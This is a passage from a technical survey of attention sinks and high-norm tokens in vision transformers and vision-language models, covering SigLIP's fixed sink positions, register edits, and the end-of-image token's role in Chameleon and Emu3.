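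*Tango* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the encoder's attention to choose which visual tokens to keep, aiming to speed up vision-language models for video by dropping the less important ones. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which has a SigLIP encoder, token number 28 of 196 almost always received the most attention. Over 100 videos, its average rank was 1.28, with a standard deviation of 0.67. In LLaVA-Video-7B, a related model, the top token was number 26. These may be the same place, because counting from zero, number 28 starts the third row of a grid 14 tokens wide, and number 26 starts the third row of a grid 13 tokens wide.

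Yin and colleagues traced the outlying values to the step where the encoder adds the position embedding to the patch. The table gives the size of the entries in a sink token and a normal token after the first layer.

| Entry | Sink token | Normal token |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 212.5 | 5.9 |
| Second largest | 35.9 | 5.6 |
| Third largest | 33.5 | 3.7 |
| Median | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The sink token has a large norm mainly because of one entry, as in the robot model. That entry is 212.5, about 530 times the median, so Yin and colleagues do not count it among the "massive activations" that other researchers have described, which should be about 1,000 times the median. The difference in origin matters more than the definition, because sink tokens are already unusual when they enter the first layer, whereas the register neurons in OpenCLIP act in the sixth.

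A third account, the web article *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers*, describes four fixed patch tokens in the bottom-left corner of SigLIP's grid. They become sinks by layer 4 and, at their peak, are the strongest sinks of any model compared. But in LLaVA-OneVision, Yin and colleagues' maps show the brightest region in the upper-left corner. The positions probably depend on the encoder version, so anyone who wants to mask or examine these tokens should first locate them in the model they are using.

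*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that a language model can develop a fixed sink on the first token even without position embeddings or any other explicit position signal. The first token is already distinct because tokens can't attend to later ones. SigLIP's patches attend in all directions, so the model relies on learned position embeddings to tell positions apart.

### Why a long position embedding fixes the key

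A token enters the first layer as the sum of its position embedding $p$ and its patch embedding $x$. Only $x$ depends on the image. If $x$ is shorter than $p$, it can turn the sum away from the direction of $p$ by at most

$$\theta_{\max} = \arcsin\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert p\rVert}$$

The next table uses a norm of 20 for $x$, close to that of a typical position embedding. Larchenko and colleagues do not report the norm of $x$, so the figures are illustrative. The last two rows assume that $x$ is at right angles to $p$ and that the patch embeddings of the two images are at right angles to each other.

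| | Cell (12,1) | Ordinary cell |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the position embedding | 313 | 22 |
| Largest possible turn | 3.7° | 65° |
| Cosine between the tokens of two images | 0.996 | 0.55 |
| Patch embedding as a share of the token's length | 6% | 67% |

Layer normalisation then brings both tokens to the same scale, which shrinks everything in the long token about ten times more than in an ordinary one. The key at (12,1) is therefore almost the same whether the patch shows a popcorn bag or a wall.

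The normalisation also has a learned factor for each entry, which could be very small for the entry that makes the token so long. In that case the large entry would hardly reach the key at all. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) examines this situation. Let $r$ be the size of the large entry divided by the token's norm, $\lambda_{\max}$ the largest learned factor, $D$ the number of entries, and $\epsilon$ the large entry's factor divided by $\lambda_{\max}$. Ignoring constant terms and the subtraction of the mean, the normalised token has a length of at most

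$$\sqrt{D}\,\lambda_{\max}\sqrt{1 - r^2 + \epsilon^2 r^2}$$

The bound falls as the large entry grows. If the other entries at (12,1) have a norm of 22 before the patch embedding is added, and $\epsilon$ is close to zero, the bound is about a tenth of what it would be without a large entry. The patch then contributes little to the key, and the layer's learned constant terms, which are the same for every image, contribute more. The key hardly depends on the image in either case.

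A constant key is not enough to create a sink. The attention that cell $s$ gets from token $i$ depends on the product $q_i \cdot k_s$, so the queries must also point towards that key. If most queries share a common component that does, the cell gets a head start in every image. To receive 29% of the attention on a grid of 256 tokens, it needs a score about 4.6 higher than the other tokens, if these all have the same score, because

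$$\frac{e^{4.6}}{e^{4.6} + 255} \approx 0.28$$

Training has to align the queries with the key. The embedding's large norm only ensures that, once they align, they do so in every image.

### A fixed target can still change its content

The calculation applies to the token as it enters the first layer, and the token could still contain information about the image at the end. A class token also starts as the same vector in every image but then collects values from the patches, and a patch token with a constant query can do the same. If the query at (12,1) gives a tenth of its attention to a patch with a dog, a tenth of that patch's value ends up in the token.

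The token's length makes this harder, because even a total addition of length 100 at right angles would turn a token of length 313 by only about 18 degrees. But if the learned factors suppress the one large entry, later layers could still use the other entries, which may vary a great deal between images. A token can therefore be a fixed target for attention and also contain a good summary.

The norms and attention maps make "content-free" a plausible description of the fixed cells in SigLIP, but neither Larchenko and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues measured the cells' content. They did not swap the tokens between images or train a linear probe on the cells, which would help to settle the question.

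Yin and colleagues provide indirect evidence about how useful these tokens are. They scored tokens by the average attention each receives from all the patches and, separately, by the attention it receives from a single global query, which resembles a class token. Fixed sinks dominated the first score more than the second. When they kept the 10% of tokens with the highest average attention, LLaVA-OneVision answered 52.7% of the questions in a video benchmark correctly, compared with 55.3% when they kept evenly spaced tokens. If the sinks had contained an especially useful summary, keeping them should have helped. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sinks, because the tokens with the most attention also tend to cluster in a few regions and leave out the rest of the frame. In their own method, Yin and colleagues masked the fixed sinks before choosing which tokens to keep.

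### Moving the embeddings into registers

Larchenko and colleagues first tried to draw attention away from the fixed positions by adding other targets for it. They added eight registers per camera inside SigLIP. In both the language model and the action network, they added extra tokens without an image patch, and in every attention layer, a learned key and value that belong to no token.

The registers did not replace the outlier cells on their own. Early in the training run, the outlier cells were unchanged and the registers had hardly moved from their starting values, probably because the attention heads already had queries that matched the outlier cells, so the registers received little attention and therefore little gradient. The outcome can differ when the alternative exists from the start. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, networks with learned extra keys in their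 attention layers did not develop massive activations.

Larchenko and colleagues then edited the network while it was training:

1. They set the registers' starting values to the position embeddings of the most attended cells.
2. They replaced the position embedding of each of those cells with the average of its neighbours.
3. They reset the optimiser's memory of past gradients for the values they had changed.

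The calculation above explains why this should work. If the patch embedding turns the token at (12,1) by less than 4 degrees, a register containing only the position embedding starts out in almost the same direction as that token. The heads that attended to the cell should attend to the register instead, and the cell becomes an ordinary patch again.

The training loss rose briefly and recovered within a few hundred steps. Afterwards, the attention maps followed the objects and the robot's grippers. In one example, the attention was on the popcorn bag the robot was reaching for.

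Larchenko and colleagues did not run an ablation comparing the robot model with an otherwise identical one that kept the old embeddings. They have evidence that the change made the maps easier to read, but no evidence that it made the robot more successful. The maps from before and after the change also come from different tasks and use different colour scales, and the later model had trained for 60,000 steps with many other improvements. The best evidence for the role of the embeddings is the order of events, since the outlier cells persisted after the registers were added and lost their role only after the embeddings were edited.

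A test without any training would be more convincing. One could take a trained SigLIP encoder, swap the long embedding with that of another cell and see whether the attention follows it. One could also give the encoder a blank image. If the fixed cells remain just as strong, the patch content cannot be singling them out. *What DINO saw* (2026) reports that researchers found artefacts in the features of other vision transformers that were largely independent of image content and resembled the network's output for an input of zeros, which pointed to the position embeddings.

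### Tokens that move in SigLIP 2

Wyatt and colleagues found that the high-norm tokens in the Base version of SigLIP 2, by contrast, vary in position between images. The highest-norm tokens at block 3 overlap with those at the end little more than chance would predict. This is evidence against long position embeddings as the cause, since they would make the same tokens stand out from the first block.

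Averaging over many images can make such tokens look fixed. Wyatt and colleagues randomly pruned tokens and estimated each token's impact as the difference that keeping it made to the predicted probability. Averaged over 50,000 images, the impact in SigLIP 2 was highest along the edges and in the corners. If the important token were in the top-left corner in half of the images and in the bottom-right corner in the other half, the average map would have two bright corners, even though neither position was important in every image. To identify a fixed token, one has to check how often the same position ranks first, as Yin and colleagues did.

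Register neurons seem to cause the high norms in SigLIP 2. Wyatt and colleagues added a blank token and moved the neurons' activations into it, using the method of Jiang and colleagues. In their pruning test at block 6, this raised the share of unchanged predictions from 8.7% to 30.9%, while a blank token alone made no difference. The result extends the mechanism to a network without a class token.

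The fixed tokens and the moving ones may have separate causes. The robot model uses SigLIP So400m, which is larger than the Base models used by Kim and colleagues and by Wyatt and colleagues, so size could play a part. So could the additional training tasks in SigLIP 2. One encoder could also have both kinds of token. Kim and colleagues found the moving tokens in SigLIP-B/16 by measuring neuron activations inside the MLP, after layer normalisation. Yin and colleagues found that this normalisation temporarily hides the outliers that come from the position embedding, so the measurements might have missed fixed tokens.

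### How a patch token can know its position

A network can give a position a special role only if it can tell that position apart from others. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) examined how four vision transformers with learned position embeddings and four with rotary ones do this. They did not include SigLIP.

Mannes and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on tokens from the networks with learned embeddings. This small network breaks a token down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. About 20 of the 3,840 features encoded position. Each typically responded to one or two neighbouring rows or columns, and together they covered the grid like a coordinate system. Near the start of one network, a linear probe identified the exact grid position of 99.7% of tokens. Setting the position features to zero reduced this to 22.9%,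 while zeroing the same number of random features left it at 99.1%. The networks also used this information, since shuffling the position features between patches, without changing the image, lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 points.

With learned embeddings, any cell can become special, including one in the middle of the image. Rotary embeddings are more restrictive because they encode only how far apart two patches are. Mannes and colleagues used a linear probe to read a token's row and column at block 4 of the rotary networks. The probe was right for 95% to 100% of patches at the border of the image but only 14% to 56% in the interior, compared with about 7% for guessing. The border probably serves as a reference point because a patch in the leftmost column has no neighbours to its left, which attention can detect from relative distances alone.

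Rotary networks may also encode position through their class token or registers. When Mannes and colleagues blocked attention to these tokens, the probe was still right for 72% to 91% of the border patches. An encoder with only rotary embeddings and no extra tokens could therefore still distinguish border patches, and a fixed sink in such a network would most likely form at the border.

SigLIP's fixed sinks are mostly near the corners, even though the model can identify a position without relying on the image border. One possible reason is that photographs rarely have their subject near a corner, so giving up a patch there loses the least useful information.

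### What a substitute for the class token would need

A patch at a fixed position would have to meet four conditions to do the work of a class token.

The network has to be able to pick out the token at the same grid position in every image. A learned position embedding makes this possible, and one with a very large norm makes it easy.

The token must be able to collect information from the whole image. SigLIP allows this in every layer, but in Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, a corner patch could do it only in the four layers with full attention.

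The readout, meaning the final image vector or the language model that receives the tokens, has to depend on this token more than on an ordinary patch. In SigLIP, the probe could give the token a large weight, or the other patches could collect its information and pass that on. Strong attention is not enough, because null sinks also receive it.

To serve as a global image representation, the token must carry different information for different images. A sink that broadcasts a constant value would not meet this requirement, even if the network broke down without it. Swapping the token between images would test this.

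The table compares the evidence from SigLIP with these conditions. It leaves out the second condition because all of these encoders give every patch access to the whole image.

| Study and encoder | Fixed position | Use by the readout or later network | Image-dependent content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larchenko and colleagues, SigLIP So400m | yes | strong attention from action tokens; effect on actions unknown | no test |
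| Yin and colleagues, SigLIP in LLaVA-OneVision | yes | global query less drawn to it than the patches are | no test |
| Kim and colleagues, SigLIP-B/16 | no evidence | deletion harms accuracy | fixed average works as a replacement |
| Wyatt and colleagues, SigLIP 2 B/16 | no, varies by image | pruning harms predictions | no test |

None of these studies looked for a fixed patch that meets all four conditions, and none shows one. They did not test the content of the tokens in the encoders proven to have fixed positions. The strongest test of content, the fixed replacement in RegCache, used tokens whose positions may vary between images, and its result suggests that the network does not rely on what those tokens contain.

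The nearest match is the top-left token in the average-pooled network of Raghu and colleagues, which is not a SigLIP model. This token has a fixed position, can attend to the whole image, and has content that varies with the image. But average pooling gives it the same weight as every other patch token, and the other tokens in late layers were largely interchangeable with it, so the summary of the image was not confined to one grid position.

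## The end-of-image token in Chameleon and Emu3

The studies of SigLIP found tokens at fixed positions but did not show that these tokens describe the image. There is better evidence that the end-of-image token does so in Chameleon, from Meta, and Emu3, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Both models read and generate images, and both put this token after every image to mark its end. Although it was not trained as a class token, most of the image information that reaches Chameleon's text tokens passes through it, while Emu3 depends on it less.

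The end-of-image token is closer to a register than to a patch token that the network has repurposed, because it never represented a patch. Its role in these models therefore doesn't show that a patch token would take on the same role.

### What each token has access to

In Chameleon and Emu3, a tokenizer replaces each small square of the image with a code from a fixed list, and one transformer processes these codes, or visual tokens, together with the text. Neither model has a separate image encoder like SigLIP. According to *Emu3* (2024), a 512 × 512 image becomes 4,096 codes, one for every 8 × 8 pixels, from a list of 32,768. Chameleon uses 1,024 codes per image, which corresponds to a 32 × 32 grid.

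Both models learn by predicting the next token, whether it is a word or an image code. This would be trivial if the network could look ahead, so it uses causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. The visual tokens enter row by row. In a grid with $R$ rows and $C$ columns, the token in row $r$ and column $c$ therefore has access to this share of the image:

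$$\frac{(r-1)\,C + c}{R\,C}$$

For Chameleon's grid, this gives the following shares.

| Position | Share of the image (%) |
|---|---|
| First row | 0.1 to 3.1 |
| Row 16 | 47.0 to 50.0 |
| Last row | 97.0 to 100 |
| End-of-image token | 100 |

Adding layers does not change these limits. In Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, a token with a restricted window can still receive distant information through other tokens. Causal attention prevents this, because the earlier tokens that a first-row token attends to have access to even less of the image. There are two small exceptions. The tokenizer uses convolutions, so a code may reflect some pixels outside its own square. And if a caption comes before the image, even the first visual token can get information about the image from it.

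A class token at the start of the sequence, where vision transformers usually put it, would be useless here because it could attend only to itself. A summary of the image has to come at the end. In Chameleon, the last visual token and the end-of-image token both have access to everything, and all the text that follows can attend to both. (Emu3 also inserts markers for line and frame breaks, so its end-of-image token may not come directly after the last patch.)

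In training, however, the last visual token has to predict the end-of-image token, which is easy when every image has the same number of codes, while the end-of-image token has to predict whatever comes next. In most of Emu3's training examples the caption precedes the image, but in some it follows, and then the end-of-image token has to predict the caption's first word. Gradients from the rest of the caption also reach the end-of-image token through attention. This token starts from the same vector for every image and doesn't represent a patch, so its whole vector can hold information that helps predict the caption.

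### Which tokens the text attends to

Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, tested whether the end-of-image token has this role. They took 100 photographs from each of 100 animal classes in ImageNet and followed each photograph with the words "This animal is a". They measured how much of the text's attention to the image part of the prompt went to each token in that part. They singled out tokens that averaged more than 1%, whereas an even spread across the about 1,025 tokens would give each roughly 0.1%.

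In the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon model, attention concentrated on the end-of-image token, the last visual token and the 32nd visual token. In the 34-billion-parameter version, it concentrated on the end-of-image token and the first and last visual tokens. In LLaVA-OneVision, little attention went to such special positions and most went to the visual tokens in between.

A large share of attention makes a token a candidate, but a null sink would also have one. To find out which candidates held information about the animal, Serra and colleagues used neighbourhood overlap. They took the vector of one token at one layer for all 10,000 images, found the 30 most similar vectors for each image, and counted how many came from the same class:

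$$\chi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{neighbours of } i \text{ with the same class as } i}{30}$$

A score of 0.4 means 12 of the 30 neighbours show the same kind of animal, while random neighbours would give about 0.01. Unlike a linear probe, this measure needs no training. It is also stricter, because a classifier may be able to extract class information that has little effect on which vectors are closest.

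In Chameleon-7B, the overlap for the end-of-image token is near zero in the first five layers and then rises quickly. It stays above 0.4 from layer 9 to the end of the 32-layer network. The overlap for ordinary visual tokens reaches about 0.2 at layer 8 and is below 0.1 from layer 15 onwards. Chameleon-34B follows the same pattern, with the end-of-image token above 0.4 after layer 16 of 48 and the visual tokens below 0.25 throughout.

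The figure for ordinary visual tokens is an average over positions, so it may understate the overlap at the best positions. Half of these tokens have access to less than half of the image, and many come before the animal appears. But the last visual token has access to the whole image, and its overlap also stays near zero in every layer of Chameleon-7B, so access alone is not enough for a high overlap. A likely reason is that the model uses visual tokens to predict the next image code, which depends more on local colour and texture than on the species. This would also explain why their overlap falls again in the later layers, where the network prepares its prediction.

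Serra and colleagues repeated the measurement with captions instead of classes, to test whether images with similar captions also had similar token vectors. The results were much the same, so the concentration of information in one token is not specific to animal classes.

### Chameleon's 32nd visual token

The 32nd visual token receives a lot of attention in Chameleon-7B. Serra and colleagues left it out of the average for ordinary visual tokens and examined it separately. Its overlap stays near zero in every layer. When they stopped the text from attending to it, the model's scores on question answering, captioning and classification did not fall.

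Its position explains much of this. If the count starts with the first patch, the 32nd token is the last one in the top row and has access to only 3.1% of the image. When the image comes first in the prompt, this token can contain information about the colour of the sky or the top edge of a tree, but at no layer can it contain information about an animal that lies entirely below the top row. Starting the count one token earlier would make no practical difference.

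The first visual token in Chameleon-34B is an even clearer case, since causal attention gives it access to only one patch, so it cannot describe the whole image. It too is among the three most attended tokens, and blocking it lowers the scores by at most 0.03. In SigLIP, where attention is not causal, finding out whether a corner token describes the whole image would require a linear probe.

Both tokens are probably attention sinks of the kind that language models often develop on early tokens. They could be null sinks, but the study doesn't measure their value vectors.

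### Blocking the end-of-image token

To test whether the model uses the information in the end-of-image token, Serra and colleagues set selected attention weights to zero. In one condition, the text could not attend to the end-of-image token. In another, it could attend to that token but not to any visual token. In both conditions, the end-of-image token could still collect information from the visual tokens.

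They used 2,000 examples each from VQAv2, a set of questions about images, and the caption datasets Flickr30k and MS-COCO. The last column gives the neighbourhood overlap for the animal images, measured at the last text token in the final layer, where the model produces its answer.

| Model | Blocked for the text | VQAv2 | Flickr30k | MS-COCO | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | nothing | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
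| | end-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| | all visual tokens | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Chameleon-34B | nothing | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| | all visual tokens | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | nothing | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| | all visual tokens | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

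In both Chameleon models, blocking the end-of-image token does more damage than blocking the other 1,024 tokens. Captions become almost useless, and the class information disappears from the last text token. As a control, Serra and colleagues blocked ten random visual tokens, which lowered the scores by no more than 0.04.

They also blocked the end-of-image token only from a certain layer onwards, starting four layers earlier each time. The overlap at the last text token fell gradually as they blocked the end-of-image token in more layers, so information passes from it to the text over a range of layers. Blocking the visual tokens instead left the overlap unchanged, no matter how many layers they blocked them in.

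The drop in question answering looks smaller, but the remaining score may be mostly guesswork, because many questions have a likely answer that doesn't require the image. Pixtral, a Mistral model that Serra and colleagues also tested, scored 0.37 when its text had no access to any visual token. So the 0.39 that Chameleon-34B scored without the end-of-image token need not reflect any knowledge of the image.

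The name "narrow gate" slightly overstates the effect for captioning and question answering. When the text could attend only to the end-of-image token, Chameleon-7B's caption scores fell by about 40% and its question-answering score by a fifth. The token fully conveyed the animal's class, but some other information evidently travels directly from the visual tokens to the text. This is plausible for questions about small details, which a single vector may not capture.

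The last visual token seems to be part of this direct route in Chameleon-7B. A later version of the paper, with higher caption scores for Chameleon, reports that blocking this token lowered the Flickr30k score from 0.34 to 0.20 and the MS-COCO score from 0.48 to 0.32. Serra and colleagues conclude that the end-of-image token is the only special position that plays a significant role, but these drops are large. Blocking a token that draws strong attention could itself disrupt the network, but blocking the 32nd token, which also draws strong attention, did no such harm. The last visual token may therefore pass on something that the overlap measure misses. In Chameleon-34B, blocking the last visual token had little effect.

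Emu3's captions depend more on the end-of-image token than on direct attention to the visual tokens, but the reverse is true of its answers to questions. Emu3's developers had released separate versions for generating and understanding images, so Serra and colleagues first fine-tuned the generating version on nearly 190,000 image-text examples to make it good at both. This fine-tuning may have changed how information passes from the image to the text.

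### Replacing one animal with another

Blocking shows that the network depends on the token, but it could also depend on a vector that is the same for every image, as OpenCLIP did with its high-norm tokens. Serra and colleagues therefore also swapped the end-of-image token between images of different animals. They chose ten pairs of classes, such as hippopotamus and jaguar, with 100 images per class. While the model processed an image of one animal, they replaced the token's vector at one layer with the vector from an image of the other.

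They then compared the model's probabilities for the next word, $q$, with those it produced for the other image, $p$:

$$\text{similarity} = \sum_w \min(q_w, p_w)$$

The similarity is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they share no words. In Chameleon-7B, the similarity peaked at 0.86 when the replacement happened at layer 15, and the predicted class changed to the other animal in 75% of cases.

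The effect depends strongly on the layer. A replacement in the first layers has no effect, because the token does not yet hold any information from the image and later layers fill it with information from the original one. After about 70% of the network's depth, the replacement comes too late, because the image information has already passed to the text. Replacement starts to work at the layers where the overlap rises, which is good evidence that both experiments detect the same information.

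In a second version, the attention layers used the other image's end-of-image token from a chosen layer through the last. When this started at the first layer, the similarity reached about 0.95 in Chameleon-7B and 0.87 in Chameleon-34B. The text could still attend to every visual token of the original image. For example, the model could describe a jaguar while the text could still attend to 1,024 visual tokens of a hippopotamus.

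The end-of-image token therefore meets all four conditions for a substitute class token: it has a fixed place, access to the whole image, an effect on the output, and content that changes with the image. But in the swap experiment the model only has to name an animal, so the result doesn't show how much detail the token holds.

### Models without the gate

Serra and colleagues ran the same blocking experiments on four other models. The table gives their MS-COCO caption scores.

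| Model | Source of the visual tokens | Generates images | Nothing blocked | End-of-image token blocked | Visual tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | SigLIP | no | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral-12B | its own vision transformer | no | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Janus-1.3B | SigLIP | yes | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| VILA-U-7B | codes from a SigLIP-based encoder | yes | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

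All four have an end-of-image token and a language model with causal attention, but their text tokens get image information from the visual tokens. No small group of positions seems essential. In Pixtral, for example, blocking the last visual token, the line-end tokens or another strongly attended token had little effect on most scores.

Causal attention therefore makes the end-of-image token a good place for a summary but does not force the model to use it. Whether the model does so probably depends partly on what the visual tokens contain when they enter the language model. In LLaVA-OneVision, SigLIP has already processed the image with unrestricted attention, so even a token from the first row can include information from the bottom of the image. Pixtral's ordinary visual tokens have an overlap of 0.24 before the first layer of the language model and 0.44 at the end. In Chameleon the overlap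 starts near zero, because a code for a small square indicates little about the species. The language model has to work out what the image shows, and the tokens at the end of the image are the first that can attend to all of it.

A token can also hold a summary that the model doesn't use. In Janus, the end-of-image token has a high overlap from the earliest layers, but blocking it changes almost nothing. Without the blocking test, Serra and colleagues could have mistaken Janus for another model with a gate.

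Janus and VILA-U also generate images, so image generation cannot be the deciding factor. The remaining difference is that Chameleon and Emu3 learned from images and text together from scratch, while the other four build on a language model trained earlier. Serra and colleagues link this to how far apart text and visual tokens stay. In Chameleon, the median cosine similarity between them is below 0.1 in every layer, and in Emu3 it falls from 0.2 towards zero. In LLaVA, it rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If text tokens can't easily use vectors so unlike their own, a single token that translates between the two would be useful.

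This explanation is hard to separate from the one based on content, because both models with a gate were trained from scratch and both use codes with little meaning of their own. A model trained from scratch on the features of a good image encoder would help to distinguish the two causes. Such models matter more now, because most leading systems take in continuous features instead of codes, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026). The results for Chameleon may not apply to these systems.

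### How the attention mask favours a position

Chameleon's mask makes some positions more suitable for a summary than others. Other masks distribute access differently. Suppose a sequence begins with $N$ visual tokens and continues with text. Token $i$ may attend to token $j$ under these conditions:

| Mask | Condition | Visual tokens with access to the whole image |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional | always | all |
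| Causal | $j \leq i$ | only the last |
| Prefix | $j \leq \max(i, N)$ | all |

Prefix attention lets visual tokens attend to each other freely, while text tokens attend only to earlier tokens. *Let ViT Speak* (Fang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train GenLIP, an image encoder without a class token. A single transformer receives an image and its caption, and the loss applies only to the caption. After training, the text part is no longer needed, and the network works as an ordinary vision transformer with bidirectional attention.

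During training, the first visual token became an attention sink, drawing most of the attention in some layers. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the attention mask. Causal attention favors the first tokens because all later tokens can attend to them, whereas bidirectional attention favors no fixed position, so sinks tend to form on patches with little content. They argue that prefix attention similarly favors the first visual token, since every text token can attend to it and it can collect information from the whole image.

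The argument explains why a few visual tokens might become summaries, but not why the first one does. Under prefix attention, every text token can attend to every visual token, and every visual token has access to the whole image, so the mask doesn't distinguish the first token from the others. In a causal model, the usual reason for a sink on the first token is that it has nothing before it to attend to, but that doesn't apply here. Something else must single it out in GenLIP, most likely the position signal. GenLIP uses rotary embeddings, and its first visual token is a corner patch. Mannes and colleagues found that border patches are the easiest to identify in networks with rotary embeddings.

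It is also doubtful that this token contains a good summary. Fang and colleagues measured its attention but didn't test its content separately or swap it between images. They trained an attention-pooling classifier on GenLIP's final visual tokens, and it reached only 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. With a gate on the output of each attention head, the sink was much weaker and accuracy was 83.1% or 84.3%, depending on the training stage. They see this as evidence that compressing the image into a sink damages the other tokens. But the classifier could have given nearly all the weight to the first token, so accuracy should not have suffered so much if that token had contained a full description of the image in the last layer. The gates also removed sudden jumps in the training loss, so the improvement may not come from the weaker sink alone.

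The same researchers trained a related network that started from a pretrained language model. Its sinks were the first two text tokens after the image, and the generated text attended little to the visual tokens. Fang and colleagues conclude that the network relied on its knowledge of language instead of the image. But the two text tokens could have been passing on visual information, since they are in nearly the same place as Chameleon's end-of-image token, directly after the image and before everything the model writes. Attention maps can't distinguish these explanations, but blocking the two tokens or swapping them between images could.

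A model can also be designed to have a summary token, under any mask that gives the token access to the whole input. *FuseLIP* (2025) describes a network that combines image codes and text with bidirectional attention and uses the final end-of-text token as its output vector. Every token can attend to every other token, so the mask gives the end-of-text token no advantage. It becomes the summary because the training loss applies to it, as with an ordinary class token.

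## What the language model takes from dominant image tokens

In Chameleon, the text gets most of its image information from one token that follows the image. Most other vision-language models pass all the patch tokens from a separate encoder to the language model. Attention in these models is often just as uneven, with a few visual tokens receiving far more than the rest, but researchers disagree about what the language model gets from those few tokens. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that they summarise the image and help with some questions. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found that they contribute almost nothing in models with ordinary full attention, where redirecting this attention hardly changed the answers.

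The two groups selected their tokens differently, and a visual token can become a sink in more than one way.

### Encoder sinks and language-model sinks

*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies several models, mainly LLaVA-1.5-7B, which combines a CLIP encoder with a language model derived from Llama 2. The language model receives CLIP's 576 patch tokens but not its class token, so any summary of the image it receives must be in the patch tokens.

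In LLaVA's attention maps, a few visual tokens received high attention whichever word the model was processing. In one image, the same tokens stood out for both "knife" and "cup". This consistency is across words within one image, whereas SigLIP's sinks appear at the same grid positions in every image. In the VOC images, 90.5% of LLaVA's high-attention tokens lay in the background, compared with 82.9% of all visual tokens.

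Inside the language model, these tokens have very large values in the same few vector entries as the beginning-of-sequence token, the marker at the start of the input and the best-known attention sink in language models. Kang and colleagues therefore identify a sink by the size of those entries relative to the whole vector:

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in D} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k^2}}$$

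In LLaVA-1.5-7B, $D$ contains entries 1415 and 2533 of the vector's $n$ = 4,096 entries, and a token counts as a sink if $\phi$ is at least 20. In a sink token, one entry therefore accounts for at least 20²/4,096, or about 10%, of the vector's squared length. The large values appear at layer 2. The same two entries are already unusually large in Llama 2, before any training on images, so the mechanism probably comes from the language model.

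Luo and colleagues instead looked at the norms of the tokens leaving the image encoder. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, most patch tokens left CLIP with a norm below 60, but three to five per image had a norm above 100. While the model generated its answer, each of these high-norm tokens received on average 1.13% of the attention, about seven times the 0.15% that an ordinary visual token received. The ratio was about 5 in one smaller model with a SigLIP encoder and about 30 in another.

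Within the language model, these tokens had their largest values in entries 982, 2494 and 3263. Luo and colleagues therefore distinguish encoder sinks, which are already unusual when they leave the encoder, from language-model sinks, which have large values in the language model's own sink entries. Kang and colleagues check only entries 1415 and 2533, so they probably miss most encoder sinks.

The distinction is useful but not strict, because encoder sinks become sinks in the language model only through the language model's training. Luo and colleagues tracked encoder sinks through the training of a model with a frozen encoder. While only the projector was being trained, no entry in these tokens' vectors exceeded 9.2 at the checkpoints they examined. After 400 steps of fine-tuning, one entry had reached 44.

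The image tokens that become sinks in the language model are already unusual at its input. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared these tokens across images in LLaVA-1.5-7B and found a cosine similarity above 0.95 before the language model's first layer. The encoder and projector therefore seem to give certain tokens a distinctive representation, and an early layer of the language model then turns those tokens into sinks.

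### What encoder sinks contain

To find out what a visual token contains, Luo and colleagues decoded it with the language model. They stopped all tokens from attending to the visual tokens, so that each passed through the layers without information from the others. They then applied the model's output layer to the result to get a word. In 300 images of cats, encoder sinks produced "cat" and related words far more often than other tokens did. The result was similar for 300 images of people.

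Linear probes, which included SigLIP, led to the same conclusion. For each COCO image, Luo and colleagues averaged the encoder sinks into one vector and five randomly chosen other tokens into another, then trained a classifier on each type of vector. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in percent.

| What the probe predicts | Guessing | CLIP, other tokens | CLIP, sinks | SigLIP, other tokens | SigLIP, sinks |
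|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object class | 10.0 | 51.2 | 86.5 | 64.7 | 85.0 |
| Brightness of the image | 25.0 | 36.1 | 65.3 | 51.5 | 72.2 |
| Quadrant with the object | 25.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 28.0 | 34.5 |
| Number of objects | 25.0 | 44.7 | 55.5 | 49.5 | 59.9 |

The sinks in both encoders hold a lot of information about what the image shows and how bright it is, but very little about where the object is. This is direct evidence that high-norm tokens can hold global information in SigLIP, which has no class token. Luo and colleagues selected tokens by norm and did not track their positions, so the result does not show whether SigLIP's fixed grid positions hold global information. The comparison with random tokens also favours the sinks somewhat, because random tokens rarely lie on the object. A vector averaged from the object's own patches might have identified the object just as well.

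A third piece of evidence is weaker. Luo and colleagues plotted how much attention each patch gave to an encoder sink inside CLIP and found that the attention came from large parts of the foreground or background, depending on the head. They took this to mean that sinks capture broad context. But this attention carries information from the sink to the patches. Plotting the sink's own attention would show where it collects information.

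### Answering from the sinks alone

To test whether the language model uses the information in the encoder sinks, Luo and colleagues gave it either only these sinks or only the other visual tokens. They expected the sinks to help with global questions about simple images and to interfere when the answer depended on local detail. GPT-4o rated 600 questions by how complex the image was and how much the question required an overall view of it. The model did well on the global questions with the sinks alone, and removing the sinks improved its performance on the local ones.

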